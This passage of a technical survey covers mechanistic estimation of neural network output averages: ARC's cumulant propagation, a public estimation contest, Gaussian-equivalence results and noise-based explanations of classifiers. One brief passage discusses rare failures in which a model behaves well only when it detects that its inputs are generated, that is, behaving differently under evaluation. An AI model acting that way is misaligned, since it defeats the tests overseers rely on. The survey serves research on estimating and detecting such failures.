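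The estimates are also smooth functions of the weights, so they can be used to train a network by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. They used it to train a "student" network with four hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" with four hidden layers of width 16. They placed the two side by side in one larger network, gave both the same noise, and used means and covariances to estimate the average squared difference between their outputs. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on batches of 36 samples, which took a comparable amount of computation.

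Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. The errors of a mechanistic estimate also tend to repeat from one training step to the next, whereas the errors of fresh samples partly cancel out.

The method's error grows with depth, unlike that of sampling. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the fourth-order version already does worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers, the squared error relative to the output variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly fit this.

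The savings are also measured in arithmetic operations, not in time. When timed on B200 graphics chips, the algorithms still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but they generally compared less well in running time than in operation counts. Most of the running time goes to a small share of the operations, which the program performs inefficiently in Python. The counts also leave out redundant work that a better program would avoid. Wu and colleagues expect more engineering to close most of this gap, but the loss of accuracy with depth needs a better algorithm.

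### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public competition on this problem. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activations of its last layer on Gaussian noise. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd multiplies each program's squared error by the share of the computing budget the program uses, and counts any share below half as half.

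The networks in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget for each was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In August 2026, a contestant who posts as jamesrahenry and had help from a language model surveyed the published entries in *A technique census of Phase 1*. The survey covers only the methods that contestants chose to describe, and most high-scoring teams did not publish theirs.

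In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so an estimate only needs to average over input directions. Several of the strongest documented entries use this property. They run the network on a fixed set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions instead of drawing directions at random.

The census traces the failure of cumulant propagation mainly to errors in the means. Each layer passes these errors on almost unchanged and adds its own, so they build up over 32 layers. Higher orders helped less as the networks got deeper. The gain from ARC's third-order version shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory. One contestant found that multiplying by a constant, about 0.992, removed two thirds of the squared error of covariance propagation (K = 2). This matched the third-order version at 32 layers with 1/500 of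 the computation, but nobody has derived the constant from theory.

A later update by jamesrahenry describes a better mechanistic method from a group called Team Puffi. It keeps the third-order cumulants and compresses the fourth-order ones into at most four patterns, which it recalculates at each layer. On 30 test networks, its squared error was 77% lower than that of the third-order version. It was also 48% lower than that of the full fourth-order version, with about 1/200 of the computation. This suggests that which terms are kept can matter more than the highest order tracked. The method's error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread directions.

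In another result from the update, a contestant called trim_qewas used the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could do, and scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, where lower is better. Team Puffi's best sampling entry, one of the strongest documented, scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Accurate means and covariances would therefore have been enough to beat it at this depth. The difficulty was carrying them through 32 layers without accumulating errors.

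The most promising compromise so far is Team Puffi's sampling entry, which also ran an analytical calculation through the first nine layers and used the result to correct the sample averages. This correction lowered the final squared error by about 18%.

AIcrowd made the networks in Phase 2 four times as wide and half as deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. An August entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gives a weight of 0.75 to a form of covariance propagation and 0.25 to sampling. It improved on its baseline by about 25% on 100 public test networks, using 9% of the computing budget. Separate prizes reward ideas instead of scores, and for these ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

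### What changes when the first layers are a generator

Cumulant propagation treats the generator and classifier as a single network. It starts from the noise and works through the generator's layers to get cumulants of the generated input, then continues through the classifier. The number of those cumulants needed depends on the classifier.

The rest of the calculation is harder than in the tests on random networks, first because the composed network can be much deeper. The conjectured error of (L/n)^K is small only when the number of layers, L, is much smaller than the number of units per layer, n. If a diffusion model ran a 20-layer network 250 times, the classifier would come after 5,000 layers, whereas the existing methods in the Challenge failed at 32. One-pass generators are much better suited to the approach.

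The second reason is that both parts of the composed network have trained weights. The generator's weights were trained to turn independent noise into realistic pictures, so they now contain the dependencies among pixels. The argument for dropping higher-order cumulants depends on weights combining activations haphazardly, which is false for a good generator.

Dropping high-order terms can halve an estimate. Suppose a generator outputs ten numbers, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first nine are independent, and the tenth is the product of the other nine. Any nine of the ten are then independent, so every cumulant that links from two to nine of them is zero. The cumulant that links all ten is the average of their product, which is always 1. Now let the classifier return 1 only when all ten numbers are +1. The true probability of that output is 1/512, because the tenth number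 must be +1 when the other nine are. A method that stops at the ninth order treats the ten numbers as independent and gives 1/1,024.

Raising the maximum order is not feasible as a general solution, because a layer of 256 units has nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, and only one of them might matter. A single line of advice would be enough to name that group.

### Advice for trained weights

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes starting the estimator with the usual low-order cumulants and adding advice that lists the particular higher-order terms training has made important. If the budget is too small for all the covariances, the advice could also list which ones to keep.

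Finding the advice is the harder problem, and ARC compares its plan for doing so to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each small change training makes to the weights, so that a good explanation of the old network becomes a good explanation of the new one. ARC has not found this algorithm and expects finding it to be much harder than the base case.

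Wu and colleagues think that estimates for learned networks are likely to require access to the networks' training history. A downloaded generator usually comes as finished weights without that history. Anyone who wanted to explain a composed network that includes one might therefore have to train a new generator and build the advice for the estimate during training.

A second proposal is to use a compressed version of the weights as the advice. ARC calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it quickly and then run it. Researchers would first find an estimator that needs no advice and works on every network that can't be compressed in this way, in the hope that such networks behave like random ones. For any other network, the advice would be its compressed form, and the estimator would work on that instead. The reasoning is that any structure that could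 make the estimate wrong is also a regularity that allows a shorter description. In the example with ten numbers, "the tenth is the product of the rest" is both the fact the estimator lacked and a shorter way to describe the output.

For ordinary networks, ARC suggests a looser version, in which the advice describes a structured distribution of weights from which the actual weights look like a random draw. Cumulant propagation could then handle the remaining randomness much as it handles an untrained network.

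ARC doubts that the idea works quite as stated. Its counterexample is a network that first applies a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its own weights, and then uses the output in the rest of its computation. The output could have a simple structure even if the weights look completely random, and nobody could work backwards from that structure to a short description of the weights. The useful advice would be a compression of the output. ARC therefore thinks the compression may sometimes have to describe quantities that the network calculates, but it doesn't give a general rule for finding them. It is also unclear whether training leaves enough time to find a compression alongside the weights.

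### Activations as sums of independent features

A different response is to replace the cumulants with a description that suits trained networks better. Interpretability researchers often find that activations look like combinations of separate features, each present in some inputs and absent from others. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, model each layer's activations as

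x = Bz + Gaussian noise,

where z is a list of independent features (not the noise input here) and each column of B is the direction in which one feature pushes the activations. Each feature has its own distribution, which need not resemble a Gaussian. Standard Gaussian noise is the special case with no features at all, so a composed network starts in the required form.

Given such a description of one layer, the method fits another to the next layer, again by deduction followed by projection, and so on through the network. Fitting a model of this type normally means running many samples and checking how well the model reconstructs them. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the quantity to minimise can be calculated without samples. The main reason is that any weighted sum of the activations is a sum of independent random variables. Convolution, a standard operation,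 combines their distributions into the distribution of the sum, including its tails.

This could help with rare events. A feature that appears in one input in a million hardly affects the means and covariances, but the model keeps its full distribution if the fit is good enough to include the feature. However, the features must be independent, so if a network makes two of them occur together, the model has to merge them or lose the connection between them.

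The result also requires each step of the network to be nonlinear in only one direction:

f(x) = Ax + w·ψ(⟨Ax, u⟩),

where ψ is a simple function such as ReLU and ⟨Ax, u⟩ is a single weighted sum. An ordinary layer with n units can be rewritten as n steps of this form, so a layer of 256 units becomes 256 steps, each with a new model to fit and a new approximation error. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of parameters that the model uses to infer each feature. Christiano and colleagues call the construction's current applicability fairly narrow.

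### The smallest trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the most theoretical progress on trained weights with a network with one very wide hidden layer. Only the weights out of that layer are trained, and the weights into it are random. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even here, since training can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones.

It instead approximates the network's output, before the final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's coefficients fit into tables, one for each degree, which serve as the advice. The tables are short enough to meet the matching sampling principle's limit on length if the hidden layer is wide enough for the accuracy required. ARC believes a program could learn them while the network trains.

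The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums of terms built by multiplying these tables together. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to add up enough terms by brute force. If it is large but not enormous, ARC needs a quick way to recognise terms too small to matter. ARC had only a partial solution when it described the problem in 2025.

ARC's researchers could not match sampling on a network whose weights were all set by training, even the 432-parameter example from *AlgZoo*. ARC gave this difficulty as a reason for the Challenge, saying that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". The one-pass ImageNet generator has 464 million parameters, about a million times as many as the *AlgZoo* example, not counting the classifier.

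## When does the generator's own structure affect the answer?

An estimate for the composed network may not require all the information in the generator's weights. If a classifier's score is the average brightness of the picture, its average output depends only on the mean value of each pixel, no matter how detailed the generator's pictures are. The average output of a classifier that detects whiskers depends on more than these means.

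The following replacement test shows whether a simple description of the generated inputs is enough:

1. Choose a summary of the generated input g(z), such as its means and covariances.
2. Choose a simpler random input x′ with the same summary.
3. Compare the classifier's average output on the two, E[f(g(z))] and E[f(x′)].

If the averages agree, the rest of the generator's structure doesn't affect the answer to this question, and a researcher can study f on x′ instead. If they differ, the summary leaves out something that affects the classifier. In the earlier example with two noise inputs, the generated input was Gaussian, so a Gaussian x′ with the same means and covariances gives the same averages for every classifier.

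If f is a weighted sum of the inputs, algebra shows that its average depends only on their means. If f is a polynomial of degree k, its average depends only on the averages of products of up to k inputs, so any x′ that matches those gives f the same average. Most neural networks are not polynomials, so answering the question for them takes a theorem or an experiment.

The choice of x′ also matters. For means and covariances, the natural choice is a Gaussian, because its higher-order cumulants are all zero. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, point out that this can't be extended to higher orders. Any distribution with a nonzero cumulant above the second order has infinitely many of them, so a replacement that matches the third order must have some higher-order structure of its own. Belrose, Pope and colleagues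 (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, choose the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random one that fits the summary. Agreement with a single replacement could still be a coincidence, so the result is stronger if every distribution with the same summary gives the same average.

### Three signs

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and let the generator output s₁, s₂ and their product s₃ = s₁s₂. Each output has mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of s₁ and s₃ is the average of s₁ × s₁s₂ = s₂, which is 0, and the other two covariances are also 0. The outputs therefore have the same means and covariances as three independent signs.

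Now suppose the classifier returns 1 when the product of the three numbers is positive. On generated inputs the product is s₁²s₂² = 1, so the classifier always returns 1. It would return 1 half the time on three independent signs or three independent standard Gaussians, both of which have the same means and covariances as the generated inputs.

The estimate is wrong by a factor of two because it lacks one number. For signs, the classifier's output can take the form

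f = (1 + s₁s₂s₃)/2,

so its average is (1 + E[s₁s₂s₃])/2. The average of the product is the third-order cumulant, which is 1 for the generated signs and 0 for independent ones. Adding this number to the summary corrects the estimate. The earlier example of ten numbers, in which the tenth was the product of the others, works in a similar way, but the missing cumulant there is of the tenth order.

The same generator gives different results for other classifiers. A classifier that returns 1 when s₁ and s₃ are both +1 passes the test, because its average is 1/4 on both generated and independent signs. A classifier that returns 1 when most of the signs are +1 fails. The generator has four equally likely outputs, (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +), and only the first has a majority of +1s, so the average is 1/4 on generated signs but 1/2 on independent ones. A majority vote only adds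 up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so the average of even a very simple classifier can depend on more than the covariances.

### A 20-bit seed

A second generator stretches a seed of 20 random bits to 40 bits. It might copy the seed into the first half of the output and calculate the second half from the seed by some complicated rule. Suppose the rule scrambles the seed so well that simple statistics, such as the chance of more than 25 ones, are about the same as for 40 uniformly random bits. A classifier that uses only such statistics passes the test with uniform bits as the replacement, and we can estimate its average without knowing the rule.

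But a generator that turns 20-bit seeds into 40-bit strings can produce at most 2²⁰ (about a million) of the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible strings. A classifier that returns 1 for the strings the generator can produce and 0 for all others will always return 1 on generated inputs. The uniform model predicts that it returns 1 with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

This classifier is easy to build because it only has to apply the rule to the first half of the string and check whether the result matches the second half. If the output did not include the seed, a program could still try all million seeds, but the work doubles with every bit added to the seed, so this becomes impossible for long seeds.

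It isn't obvious that any short list of covariances or higher-order cumulants would correct this estimate, because the classifier checks the whole rule. The estimator has to take into account what the generator computes, but it may not need an explanation of why the rule produces random-looking bits. Someone who notices that the classifier repeats the generator's calculation can conclude that the two results always match, whatever the rule is.

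The example also shows why the test has to specify the classifier. The total variation distance between g(z) and x′ is at least 1 − 2⁻²⁰, almost the maximum, even though every simple statistic is nearly the same for both distributions.

### Guarantees for simple classifiers

Computer scientists say that a distribution "fools" a classifier if the classifier's average output is nearly the same on that distribution as on uniformly random inputs. They have proved that some summaries are sufficient for a whole class of classifiers.

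A halfspace is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, as a majority vote does. *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues, 2009) considers random signs of which any k are independent, even if larger groups are not. It proves that every such distribution fools every halfspace with error at most ε if k is at least of order log²(1/ε)/ε². The required k doesn't depend on the number of inputs or on the weights. In the example with three signs, k is only 2, which is why the majority vote could have such a large error.

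*Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) extends the guarantee to classifiers that combine several halfspaces. For fair random bits, the k in its theorem grows as d⁴s²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where s and d are the size and depth of the combination. More complicated classifiers may therefore depend on relationships among larger groups of inputs.

These guarantees are of little use for rare events because ε is an absolute error. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a lower bound on k of order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)). For an error of one in a million, this is tens of billions, up to a constant factor. A 32-by-32 colour image has only 3,072 numbers, so the theorem would apply only if all of them were independent.

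### Gaussian equivalence

Combining many inputs can make the generator's structure matter less. For example, a classifier that returns 1 when the sum of 3,000 signs is positive does so with probability 48.3% if the signs come from 1,000 independent copies of the three-sign generator, and 49.3% if all the signs are independent. With a single copy, the probabilities were 25% and 50%. As in a wide random network, the sum of many signs is close to Gaussian, so its mean and variance nearly determine its distribution. However, a classifier that multiplied the three signs from one copy would still always return 1.

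*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to networks that learn from generated images. A generator turns D independent Gaussian numbers into an input of N numbers. A small "teacher" network with random weights calculates the correct label directly from the noise, and a "student" network with one hidden layer learns to predict this label from the generated input. The student's test error is half the average squared difference between its output and the teacher's. This error is therefore the average output, over the noise, of a larger network in which the generator and student form one branch and the teacher forms the other.

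Each hidden unit in the student calculates a weighted sum of the N inputs. The rest of the student uses only these sums, and the teacher uses only a few weighted sums of the noise. If all these sums are jointly Gaussian, a condition Goldt and colleagues call the Gaussian equivalence property, the error depends only on the sums' means and covariances. Their equations then predict how the student's error changes throughout training, and the generator affects these equations only through the covariances between inputs and the covariances between inputs and noise.

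They proved a version of this result for generators with a single layer, x = σ(Ac), where c is the noise, A is a matrix of weights and σ is a smooth function. The main conditions are:

- Each row of A has length 1, and the student's weights stay bounded.
- The rows of A are only weakly related overall. The sum of the fourth powers of their inner products, over all pairs, must grow more slowly than √N.
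- The student's weights avoid a few directions in which small dependencies among the inputs add up.

The second condition allows small groups of inputs to depend strongly on one another, as neighbouring pixels do. The third condition is stricter for ReLU than for functions such as tanh because ReLU's polynomial approximation has a quadratic term. If A is random and σ is an odd function like tanh, the distance between the true distribution of the sums and a Gaussian is of order 1/√N.

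For deep generators, Gaussian equivalence is a conjecture supported by experiments. Goldt and colleagues trained realNVP, a normalizing flow with 3,072 noise inputs, 3,072 outputs and about 6.3 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The teacher and student had two hidden units each, and the predicted error closely matched the error in a single training run. The theory also worked for a five-layer convolutional generator with random weights. Agreement was similarly good for a version of that generator trained on greyscale CIFAR-100 images, where the task was logistic regression on randomly chosen features of the images.

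The two tables can be larger than the generator. For realNVP they contain about 14 million distinct numbers, more than twice the generator's parameter count, so replacing the generator makes the analysis easier without shortening the description. Goldt and colleagues estimated the tables by sampling from the generator, so their predictions are not mechanistic in ARC's sense. Cumulant propagation could in principle compute the covariances from the generator's weights instead.

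The students in these experiments were also very small, and the labels came from random teachers. Real labels, such as whether a picture shows a cat, may depend on the pixels in a more complicated way.

### GAN images as Gaussian mixtures

Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures*, asked whether a Gaussian mixture could stand in for the features that an image-recognition network extracts from realistic images made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). The mixture has a separate Gaussian for each category, with its own mean and covariance.

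A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Their argument starts from the fact that any Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise that returns a single number stays close to its average, with the probability of a large deviation falling off very quickly. This property is called concentration. The usual layers of generators and feature-extracting networks are Lipschitz, so the features of GAN images inherit concentration from the noise. This is useful only if the limit for the whole network doesn't grow with the network's size. Some training methods help by restricting how much each layer can stretch its input, including the one used for BigGAN, the GAN in their experiments.

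Seddik and colleagues then considered the Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of the features of every pair of images and is the only form in which many standard classification methods use the data. They proved that, when the numbers of images and features are both large and in a fixed ratio, the matrix's eigenvalues and main eigenvectors behave as they would for a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances. The theorem assumes that the number of categories and the size of their means are limited. The approximation error shrinks roughly as √(log p / p), where p is the number of features.

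The experiment used 1,500 generated images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers. Three standard networks, ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet201, turned the images into features. The eigenvalues and the two leading eigenvectors closely matched those of the corresponding Gaussian mixture, as they did for real ImageNet photographs of the three categories. The conclusion applies to linear classifiers, which score each category by a weighted sum of the features.

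The replacement here takes place after a deep network has processed the images, which matters. In the example with three signs, suppose a first layer outputs the product s₁s₂s₃ as a feature. The mean of that feature is 1, so the features' means now contain information that the inputs' covariances lacked. Similarly, the means and covariances of image features can depend on complicated relationships among pixels. Seddik and colleagues' result may make the last step of a classifier easier to analyse, but someone still has to work out how the earlier layers transform the generator's structure.

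*Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to images from diffusion models. Linear classifiers trained on these images matched the test error of those trained on a Gaussian mixture with the same mean and covariance for each category. Existing theorems do not explain this result, because they assume that the data vary by a comparable amount in every direction, whereas the generated images varied a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in many others.

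Ghane and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which logistic regression behaved on GAN images as it would on a Gaussian mixture, but did not on real CIFAR-10 images. Generated images can therefore be simpler than real ones, so a summary that works for g(z) may be inadequate for the photographs that g imitates.

### Where means and covariances fail

Whether the generator's structure affects the answer depends on the quantity being estimated as much as on the classifier. For a linear predictor of a numerical label, the squared error is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs and the label, so its average depends only on their means and covariances. The share of predictions above a threshold, however, depends on the full distribution of the predictions.

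In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a simple case in which this difference matters. They passed Gaussian noise with d entries through a layer of random weights and trained a linear predictor on the result. The random layer has the same form as Goldt and colleagues' one-layer generator, but the number of features and the number of training examples grow in proportion to d², whereas in the earlier theory they grew in proportion to d.

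The experiments compared labels that depended on a random combination of a very large number of products of the inputs with labels that depended on a single direction in the input. The standard Gaussian theory predicts the same errors for both. Its predictions were correct for the first kind of label in all the tests, with d = 50 and about 1,250 examples in the main comparison. For the second kind, they were correct when both training and testing used squared error, but wrong when either used a measure common in classification instead.

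The reason is that part of the predictor's score has a distribution like

S = (G² − 1)/√2,

where G is a standard Gaussian. S has mean 0 and variance 1, as a standard Gaussian does, but it can be much larger than it can be negative. The probability that S exceeds 3 is about 2.2%, compared with 0.13% for a standard Gaussian. For a threshold of 5 the probabilities are about 0.45% and 0.00003%, so the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of more than 15,000. The average of S² is 1 in both cases, so an estimate of this average would give no sign of the problem.

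Wen and colleagues correct the theory by adding a few non-Gaussian components for the directions that determine the label and keeping the rest of the features Gaussian. They prove that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors for a broad class of labels. Using it requires more information than the covariance matrix, but far less than the full distribution of the features.

A more general analysis reaches a similar conclusion. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied linear predictors on data that need not be Gaussian, including data that a Lipschitz generator makes from Gaussian noise. They found that the score on a new input x behaves approximately like

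μ·x + αz,

where μ is the average of the weights that training would produce over many training sets, α is a number and z is an independent standard Gaussian. The second term comes from the random variation in the learned weights. The score is therefore Gaussian only if the single weighted sum μ·x is Gaussian. Part of the derivation rests on a conjecture.

In one of their experiments, the predictor learned from 50 examples, each with 30 independent inputs drawn from a two-peaked distribution. When training used squared error, Gaussian data with the same means and covariances predicted the test error correctly, even though the scores were not Gaussian. When the loss also included absolute error, the predictions no longer matched the test error. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) likewise found that a linear classifier's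 scores stop being Gaussian when the factors that carry information about the category are not Gaussian.

### What classifiers learn to use

As training goes on, classifiers tend to depend on more of the data's structure. Refinetti and colleagues first showed this for a single artificial neuron that learned to separate two classes of points, each filling a rectangle. Early in training, the neuron's weights pointed from the mean of one class towards the mean of the other. They then turned towards the direction that is best given only the means and covariances. Finally, fourth-order cumulants, which reflect the rectangular shape, moved them closer to the ideal solution. The weights came to depend on more detailed statistics of the data, but the function did not become more complicated, since the boundary between the classes was a straight line throughout.

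For larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues used three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training images. The simplest was a Gaussian mixture that matched the mean and covariance of each category. The second came from ten GANs, one per category, and the third was a collection other researchers had already generated with a diffusion model. They trained copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the real images and on each imitation, starting from the same weights, and tested all of them on real photographs. The network trained on the Gaussian mixture did about as well as the one trained on real images for about 50 training steps. The network trained on GAN images did so for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on diffusion images for about 2,000.

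A ResNet18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet went through the same stages when it trained on CIFAR-10. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the stages, that random starting weights favour low-order statistics because they average many inputs together. The results also suggest that a classifier may need only part of the higher-order structure. Networks trained on the GAN images and the diffusion images performed alike for a long time after the Gaussian mixture had stopped being adequate, even though the third-order cumulants of the two sets were probably not identical. If classifiers need only part of this structure, that would help an estimator that has advice about which cumulants matter.

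Belrose and colleagues came closer to the replacement test. They trained networks on real images and, at many points during training, tested them on artificial images that matched only the low-order statistics of each category. Early in training, the networks classified many of these correctly. For some datasets, they briefly did better on images with independently chosen pixels than on real ones. Accuracy peaked first on images that matched only the means, then later and higher on images that also matched the covariances. Both accuracies then declined, often below the 10% expected from random guessing.

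They also edited real images so that the means and covariances of one category matched those of another. After 1,024 training steps, a ConvNeXt network put over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images in the new category, responding to the means and covariances even though other features of the original object remained. This effect also weakened with further training.

The results depended on the dataset but little on the size of the network. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy hardly declined on the artificial images. Random images with the means and covariances of MNIST are already recognisable as digits, whereas those generated the same way for CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or cats. A covariance matrix may therefore be nearly enough for a digit classifier but badly inadequate for one that classifies photographs.

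Something similar happens with text. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences correspond to the moments (averages of products) of the numbers a language model uses to represent the text. They then tested Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on random text that matched real text's frequencies of single tokens or pairs. The models' predictions improved at first, got worse between roughly 250 and 1,000 training steps, and then improved again, probably because the models had learned to pick up the random text's statistics while reading it. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) also reports that language models stop improving on relationships among a few tokens while they continue to learn relationships among many.

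Recent work mostly supports these findings. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) altered training data to remove information about the category from its low-order statistics, which made the data harder for networks to learn. In some cases, the alteration accidentally added new information about the category to higher-order statistics, and the networks learned to use it after many passes through the data. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) introduces a generator that lets researchers adjust lopsidedness and tail heaviness separately and measure how each affects learning.

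*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that diffusion models also learn relationships between pairs of pixels before higher-order ones. An undertrained generator may therefore produce images that a covariance matrix describes fairly well, and a better generator may make the classifier harder to explain.

This pattern is more certain than its cause. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how networks train, suggests that networks may learn common patterns first, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be the ones that low-order statistics describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that experiments that alter the training data would give the strongest evidence about the effects of data statistics, but that their cost makes them rare at realistic scales.

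These results are compatible with Gaussian equivalence. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian theory applies early in training, before the higher-order cumulants start to matter. A fully trained image classifier can fail the replacement test on pixels and still pass it on the features just before its last layer.

### Choosing a summary for rare failures

Even with the same generator, one explanation may therefore need only a covariance matrix while another needs the entire generator. For a common output, researchers can test whether a simpler summary of the generator is enough by drawing a few thousand inputs from each and checking whether the average changes noticeably. For a very rare failure, neither set of samples would contain a case, so the summary would seem adequate even if it wasn't.

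Most of the theorems do not help with rare failures either, because they bound the absolute error or describe what happens as networks become infinitely large. In these cases, the argument for leaving out part of the generator has to come from the weights of the composed network.

The classifiers that worry safety researchers may also resemble the one that recognises 40-bit strings. A model that behaves well only when its input comes from a generator must detect some trace of the generator. Khan and colleagues' detectors show that ordinary networks can learn to do this almost perfectly for some images. A Gaussian replacement would probably remove the traces the model relies on, so the estimate would describe its behaviour on inputs it does not recognise as generated.

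Wen and colleagues' correction suggests a compromise between the two: starting with the covariances and adding the few components that the classifier's output depends on. In their model, the formula for the label shows which components these are. For a trained image classifier, finding them is part of the problem of finding good advice.

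## What do explanations in terms of the noise say about the classifier?

People who want a classifier explained usually want to know why it labeled a particular picture "cat", not how often it returns that label. Such an explanation names the properties of the input that led to the output and, unlike ARC's advice, has to be readable. An obvious way to produce one from the composed network is to treat the noise inputs as the properties and find which of them f(g(z)) responds to most.

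With this approach, every change to the noise gives another input the generator can produce. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, illustrate why this matters with a rejected loan applicant, who gains nothing from learning that a negative number of late payments would have changed the decision.

### The gradient with respect to the noise

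The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. For the composed network, the chain rule gives it in terms of two simpler sets of rates. A small change in the noise input zᵢ changes each coordinate xᵣ of the generated input at the rate ∂xᵣ/∂zᵢ, and each of those changes affects the score at the rate ∂f/∂xᵣ. Adding up the effects gives

∂f(g(z))/∂zᵢ = Σᵣ (∂f/∂xᵣ)(∂xᵣ/∂zᵢ).

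The generator's Jacobian, J, is the table of all the rates ∂xᵣ/∂zᵢ, with one row for each coordinate of the input and one column for each noise input. In matrix form, the rule is

gradient with respect to z = Jᵀ × (gradient of f with respect to x).

In the earlier example g(z) = (2z₁, z₁ + z₂), the columns of J are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The classifier compares x₁ + x₂ with a threshold, so the gradient of its output is zero almost everywhere. An explanation therefore has to use the score x₁ + x₂, whose gradient with respect to x is (1, 1). Multiplying this gradient by Jᵀ gives (3, 1), which matches the gradient of the composed network's score, 3z₁ + z₂, with respect to z.

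This multiplication hides some of the classifier's behaviour. Suppose g(z) = (z, z), so the two pixels are always equal, and the classifier's score is x₁ − x₂. The classifier reacts strongly to any difference between the pixels, but the gradient with respect to z is 1 − 1 = 0. This is correct for generated pictures, which all have a score of zero. In general, the multiplication removes any part of the classifier's gradient that is at right angles to every column of J. If the generator has d noise inputs, J has d columns, so at most d independent directions remain. One of the generators that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained turns 8 numbers into a picture of 784 pixels, so the multiplication removes at least 776 independent directions.

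The generator also magnifies the gradient with respect to the noise in the directions it stretches. If x₁ = 100z₁, x₂ = z₂ and the score is x₁ + 10x₂, the classifier is ten times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁, but the gradient with respect to the noise is (100, 10), which gives z₁ ten times as much credit as z₂. This ranking is sensible because x₁ varies 100 times as much as x₂ in the generated data, but it depends on the data as well as the classifier.

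### Rotating the noise

The credit also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The density of standard Gaussian noise depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged. For any rotation R, a second generator can undo the rotation and then run the first:

g′(z′) = g(Rᵀz′), where z′ = Rz.

As *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) explains, the network's first layer can absorb this extra step. The two generators then produce the same distribution of inputs, so the classifier has the same average output on both, and no amount of data can distinguish between them. The review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives the traditional name for this problem, "factor rotation indeterminacy".

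In the two-number example, a 45-degree rotation gives the new noise inputs

a = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard Gaussians. The generator becomes g′(a, b) = (√2(a + b), √2b), which produces inputs with the same variances, 4 and 2, and the same covariance, 2. The score changes from 3z₁ + z₂ to about 1.41a + 2.83b. Its variance is still 10, so the probability that it exceeds 6 is still about 0.029.

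However, the explanation has changed. One natural way to measure each noise input's credit is by its share of the score's variance. In the original coordinates, the first input accounts for 90% and the second for 10%. After the rotation, the shares are 20% and 80%. Rotating the original coordinates by about 18 degrees in the opposite direction instead gives the first input all the credit.

Changing the type of noise doesn't remove the problem. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* shows that one can convert independent noise with any continuous distribution to Gaussian noise, rotate it and convert it back. Random bits have a similar ambiguity. If z₁ and z₂ are independent fair bits, then so are w₁ = z₁ XOR z₂ and w₂ = z₂. A classifier that returns z₁ ignores the second bit in the original coordinates, but in the new coordinates it returns w₁ XOR w₂, so flipping the second bit always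 changes the output.

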